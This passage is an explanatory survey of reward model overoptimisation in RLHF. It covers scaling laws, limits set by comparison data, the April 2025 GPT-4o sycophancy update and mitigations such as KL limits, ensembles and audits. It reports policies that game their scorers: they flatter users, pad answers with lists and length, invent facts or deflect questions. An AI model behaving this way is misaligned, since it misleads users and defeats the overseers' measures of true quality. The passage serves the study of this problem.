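They looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. One, Starling 7B-alpha, scored 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model, and the scores looked approximately normal. Its scores for random strings of tokens were harder to classify. They also searched for token sequences with very high scores. A policy that wrote the best one in 1% of its outputs would raise its average score by about 0.02 at a KL divergence of 13.35, so the sequence is no use to a policy under a KL penalty. The search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, so it can't rule out worse cases.

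Light-tailed errors do not ensure that harder selection finds better answers if the errors depend on quality. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which quality is normally distributed and the scorer is unbiased at every level of quality. It scores very good and very bad answers exactly right, but makes normally distributed errors with a variance of 4 on answers within one standard deviation of the average. Very high scores then come almost entirely from overrated mediocre answers. The harder a team selects, the closer the chosen answers get to average quality.

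Errors can also grow as the policy moves towards kinds of answers that judges never saw. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), strong optimisation pushes a policy into regions that the scorer's training data barely covered, where superficial traits come to dominate the score. Length would be such a trait for the linear scorer fitted to PRISM's short answers.

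### The 2022 scaling laws

Measuring overoptimisation takes far more human judgements than most teams can afford, because the true quality of the answers has to be estimated again at every stage of training. Gao and colleagues avoided this by using a large reward model in place of human judges. This gold scorer was InstructGPT's reward model with 6 billion weights. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred, and kept 10% of the pairs for validation. They fitted smaller scorers, with 3 million to 3 billion weights, to the remaining labels. They then optimised a policy against each small scorer and tracked the scores that the gold scorer gave the policy's answers.

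The gold score rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas described the gain:

best-of-N: d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: d(a − b·ln d)

The numbers a and b depend on the scorer, its training data and the method. In the normal case the gain from a KL-penalised policy is exactly proportional to d, so a is the initial slope for best-of-N and b determines how strongly the curve bends down. The best-of-N formula peaks at d = a/(2b), and the reinforcement learning formula at d = e^(a/b − 1). The team chose the best-of-N formula from experiments with up to 1,000 draws and then tested its predictions with up to 60,000, which is a stronger test than fitting a curve afterwards.

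Larger scorers had a smaller b, so their gold scores peaked later and higher. More comparisons also helped, but scorers fitted to fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. Four passes over the same comparisons gave the same gold score as one pass, but one pass over four times as many comparisons did substantially better. A policy with 6 billion weights gained less than one with 1.2 billion because it started better, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

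Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-N for the same improvement, so a KL limit that suits one method doesn't suit the other.

Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to unfamiliar answers, because independent normal noise could not produce it. Kwa and colleagues found no clear heavy tails in open reward models and likewise suspect that the errors depended on quality. Neither team established the mechanism directly.

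The gold scorer was a GPT-3 model, like the scorers fitted to it, so they may have shared errors that the experiment could not reveal. The experiment also can't show what happens when the human judges reward the wrong thing.

Overoptimisation also occurs without a separate scorer. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafael Rafailov and colleagues studied DPO and similar methods, which train the policy directly on comparisons. They used GPT-4's verdicts in place of a gold scorer and found that the reinforcement learning formula fitted these policies too. A quadratic curve in d fitted about as well, so the evidence for the rise and fall is stronger than the evidence for the exact formula.

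### How much optimisation the comparisons support

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad and colleagues propose one. For M comparisons and a KL budget of K, they argue that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

Their model treats the true quality of every possible answer as an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. For each prompt, a random share p of these answers is relevant. The starting policy does not depend on quality, and the new policy may depend on the comparisons in any way that stays within its KL budget.

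The proof establishes two separate limits. The first comes from the budget, which restricts even a policy with access to the true quality of every answer to a gain of at most σ√(2K). This is the normal case above with a perfect scorer.

The second comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and the policy has no information about the rest, so choosing one of those gains nothing on average. The policy can do no better than to pick the best compared answer that is relevant to the prompt. There are at most 2pM of these on average, and the best of that many normal draws is limited in turn. Together,

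gain ≤ σ√(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

Aouad and colleagues also show that a policy can get close to this limit. They choose about √(2M) answers and compare every pair once, which takes no more than M comparisons and gives a complete ranking. The policy then draws about e^K of the relevant ones at random and picks the highest-ranked. If judges make Bradley–Terry errors, ranking the answers by their share of wins works almost as well when M is large.

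Because of the logarithm, the cap on the gain rises slowly with the number of comparisons. With p = 1%, the cap is 2.47 standard deviations for a thousand comparisons and 4.45 for a million. The result also suggests a budget of about ln(pM). Collecting ten times as many comparisons adds 2.3 to this budget, enough for best-of-N to use about ten times as many draws. Beyond this budget, the theorem predicts a plateau but not a fall, which depends on the errors of the scorer in use.

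The assumption of independent qualities is strong because it implies that a comparison carries information about only two answers. A deep scorer learns features that apply to many others, so experiments are needed to test whether the formula describes real scorers.

Aouad and colleagues fitted scorers with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights to between 600 and 300,000 comparisons labelled by their 70-billion-weight gold scorer. They then used each scorer to pick from up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts, and recorded the highest average gain in gold score at any number of draws. They repeated this with "tilting", which reweights the same 8,192 answers by e^(score/β) to imitate KL-penalised reinforcement learning. In some runs they also added noise that changed 33.6% of the labels.

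The table shows how well four formulas fitted the peak gains under tilting. Each entry is an R², the share of variation that the formula explains, based on ten amounts of data. The R² values for best-of-N are within about 0.01 of these.

| Scorer | Labels | √log M | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion weights | Exact | 0.991 | 0.988 | 0.795 | 0.564 |
| 0.6 billion weights | Noisy | 0.947 | 0.949 | 0.767 | 0.527 |
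| 1.7 billion weights | Noisy | 0.953 | 0.948 | 0.734 | 0.502 |
| 4 billion weights | Exact | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

Logarithmic growth, whether as log M or √(log M), clearly fitted the results better than growth in proportion to M or √M. It is less certain that √(log M) is a better fit than log M. For the smallest scorer, log M fitted almost as well with exact labels and slightly better with noisy ones, and neither difference was statistically significant. For the two larger scorers, √(log M) fitted better when the labels were exact. The two formulas have nearly the same shape over this range of M, so separating them would take much more data.

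The number of prompts rose with the number of comparisons, from two prompts to 1,000, so the experiment can't show which mattered more. The experiment also didn't include training a policy. Best-of-N and tilting both choose among answers generated by the starting policy, while reinforcement learning can lead a policy to generate answers that would never appear in 8,192 draws. Unfamiliar answers do the most damage in that setting, so the budget ln(pM) may be too large for real training. The formula also still needs testing on human preferences, since a 70-billion-weight model judged the answers.

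### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On Friday 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday to limit the harm and began restoring the earlier version the next day.

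OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, each with its own weight. This update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI says this signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and the company believes that the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

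Besides introducing the thumbs data, the update changed how the model used fresh data and its memory of earlier conversations. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each change had looked beneficial on its own but that the combination may have caused the problem. Its account therefore doesn't show how much the thumbs data contributed. OpenAI's earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, gives a simpler explanation, that the company focused too much on short-term feedback.

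OpenAI's standard evaluations before the update looked good, but none of those used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released the model because of the positive results from users.

A gold scorer that stands in for the judges could not have exposed this kind of failure. The users in the trial liked the answers, so a scorer that predicted their clicks perfectly would have had the same fault. The trial also relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, so it shared a weakness with the new training signal. OpenAI has since said that it will add tests for sycophancy and treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a release, even when the user trials look good.

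### Stopping in time

The simplest remedy is to limit how far the policy moves. Gao and colleagues trained policies with KL penalties of different strengths and found that the gold score depended only on the KL divergence reached. A penalty made training settle at a smaller divergence, which affected the gold score in the same way as stopping early. At a given divergence, the penalty raised the fitted score but did not measurably improve the gold score. They warn that this finding could be sensitive to the training settings.

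A limit prevents the worst losses, but it doesn't make the scorer any better. It also has to be set at the right strictness. In the example with the garbled answer, true quality is higher at β = 1 than at β = 2, so a limit that is too strict loses part of the gain. At β = 0.5 the limit is too loose, and nearly everything is lost.

The team can't find the point where quality peaks by watching the score, because the score keeps rising past it. They need a separate measurement, preferably from people who compare answers written at different stages of training. A second scorer is a cheaper check. Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic tried this in 2022 by fitting two scorers to separate halves of their comparisons, training a policy on one and checking it with the other. Both scores rose, but a gap opened between them as the policy moved away from its starting point. In *Helping or Herding?*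 (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues point out that the two scorers had the same pretraining data, so the gap may understate the problem.

### Ensembles and pessimistic scores

If separately trained scorers make different mistakes, combining their scores should remove some of them. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Thomas Coste and colleagues, 2023) compares three ways to do this: taking the average, taking the lowest score, and subtracting a multiple of the variance from the average.

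Suppose four scorers give a bad answer a 1 and a fifth gives it a 6, while all five give a better answer 1.8. Averaging the scores favours the bad answer, 2 to 1.8. Taking the lowest score favours the better answer, 1.8 to 1. Subtracting half the variance from the average also favours the better answer, 1.8 to 0, because the bad answer's scores have a variance of 4. If all five scorers gave the bad answer a 6, it would win under all three rules.

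Eisenstein and colleagues tested how often scorers share such mistakes. They pretrained five language models, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each of them five times on the same human comparisons. The 25 scorers had almost the same held-out accuracy, but two scorers from different pretraining runs picked different answers from the same set of 16 more than half the time.

Bradley–Terry fitting does not set a zero point for each prompt's scores, so the lowest or median score from several scorers means little unless the scorers share a zero point. Researchers have therefore added a small penalty to the loss that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

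On summaries of Reddit posts, the largest scorers tested, when used alone, picked summaries that beat those of the starting policy 85.3% of the time. Ensembles of five scorers from the same pretraining run raised this to 87.3%, and ensembles of five from different pretraining runs raised it to 90%. A bigger scorer trained on the same comparisons judged the summaries, which may inflate all three figures, but a separate language model also preferred the ensembles' choices. In reinforcement learning, quality as measured by the bigger scorer fell most often with single scorers and least often with ensembles from different pretraining runs.

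Some errors remained because all the scorers shared them. When the researchers trained a chatbot against the ensemble, the share of answers formatted as lists rose to roughly 50%, compared with about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human data. Summaries doubled in length. When the scorers measured factual accuracy instead, the policy wrote shorter summaries and left out numbers, which gave it fewer chances to be wrong.

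Shared errors reduce the benefit of combining scorers. In the normal case, choosing the best of 16 with one scorer that correlates 0.6 with quality gives a gain of 1.06. Five such scorers with independent errors would raise the gain to 1.52. If the errors of every pair of scorers have a correlation of 0.5, five scorers give a gain of only 1.23, and an unlimited number would raise it to just 1.28. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) also analyses ensembles through the covariance of their errors, but cautions that covariance does not fully model a policy that seeks out weaknesses.

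An experiment with checkable answers supports the caution. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a policy on school maths problems, using the verdicts of several language models as the reward. The ensemble gave a smoother reward than a single evaluator. Late in training, though, the reward kept rising while the share of correct answers fell, as also happened with one evaluator.

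Taking the lowest score or subtracting the variance roughly approximates the pessimistic score, which has a guarantee for linear scorers. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) proposes a more systematic version, in which the scorer predicts a distribution of scores for each answer and a formula converts that distribution into one cautious score. The measured benefit of caution has been small so far. Eisenstein and colleagues found that plain averaging usually did as well as any other rule and that taking the lowest score was generally worse.

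Ensembles of scorers measure uncertainty well near the training data but may underestimate it far away, where all the scorers may extend the same trend in the same wrong direction. An optimised policy tends to move towards those distant answers, so a penalty based on the ensemble's uncertainty may be too small for the answers that most need it.

### Fresh comparisons and audits

Asking people to compare the policy's new answers deals directly with unfamiliar items. Bai and colleagues did this in 2022, periodically collecting new comparisons and fitting a new scorer to them. In the garbled-answer example, about one answer in a thousand in the original data would be garbled. At β = 0.5 the policy writes garbled answers 41.5% of the time, so even a small batch of new comparisons would include many of them, and judges would mark them down.

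Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit. If a team splits the same total distance d into k equal rounds and fits a new scorer before each one, the final gain rises by

b × d × ln k

Four rounds add 1.39 × b × d, and sixteen rounds add only twice as much. These figures are calculated rather than measured, and they assume that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. The calculation must fail when the rounds become very short. New comparisons also cost money in each round, and they can't correct a mistake that the judges share, so more thumbs-up data would not have fixed GPT-4o's flattery.

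*Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) tests a different use of new checks. It uses the economic term "rent" for the part of a score gain that is not matched by better true quality. In experiments with three model families and two gold scorers, 41% to 66% of the gain in fitted score from reinforcement learning was rent, while the gold score levelled off.

The fault a policy developed depended on what its scorer rewarded. Neither of the two fitted scorers checked facts. One gave higher scores to confident details, and policies trained on it invented facts about nonexistent things in 97% to 100% of tests. The other gave higher scores to displays of diligence, and policies trained on it deflected 67% to 98% of factual questions. The researchers had matched the two scorers for accuracy, so an accuracy test would not have predicted which fault a policy would develop.

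They then audited the policy's answers and fined it for rent. With the expected fine held constant, frequent mild audits worked better than rare severe ones. For example, a fine of 1 on a tenth of the answers should work better than a fine of 10 on a hundredth, although the expected fine is the same. Auditing answers at random was as efficient per audit as targeting suspicious ones, so a team would not have to guess in advance where its scorer is weak. Like the earlier scaling studies, the experiments used gold scorers in place of people, so they don't show how well human auditors would do.
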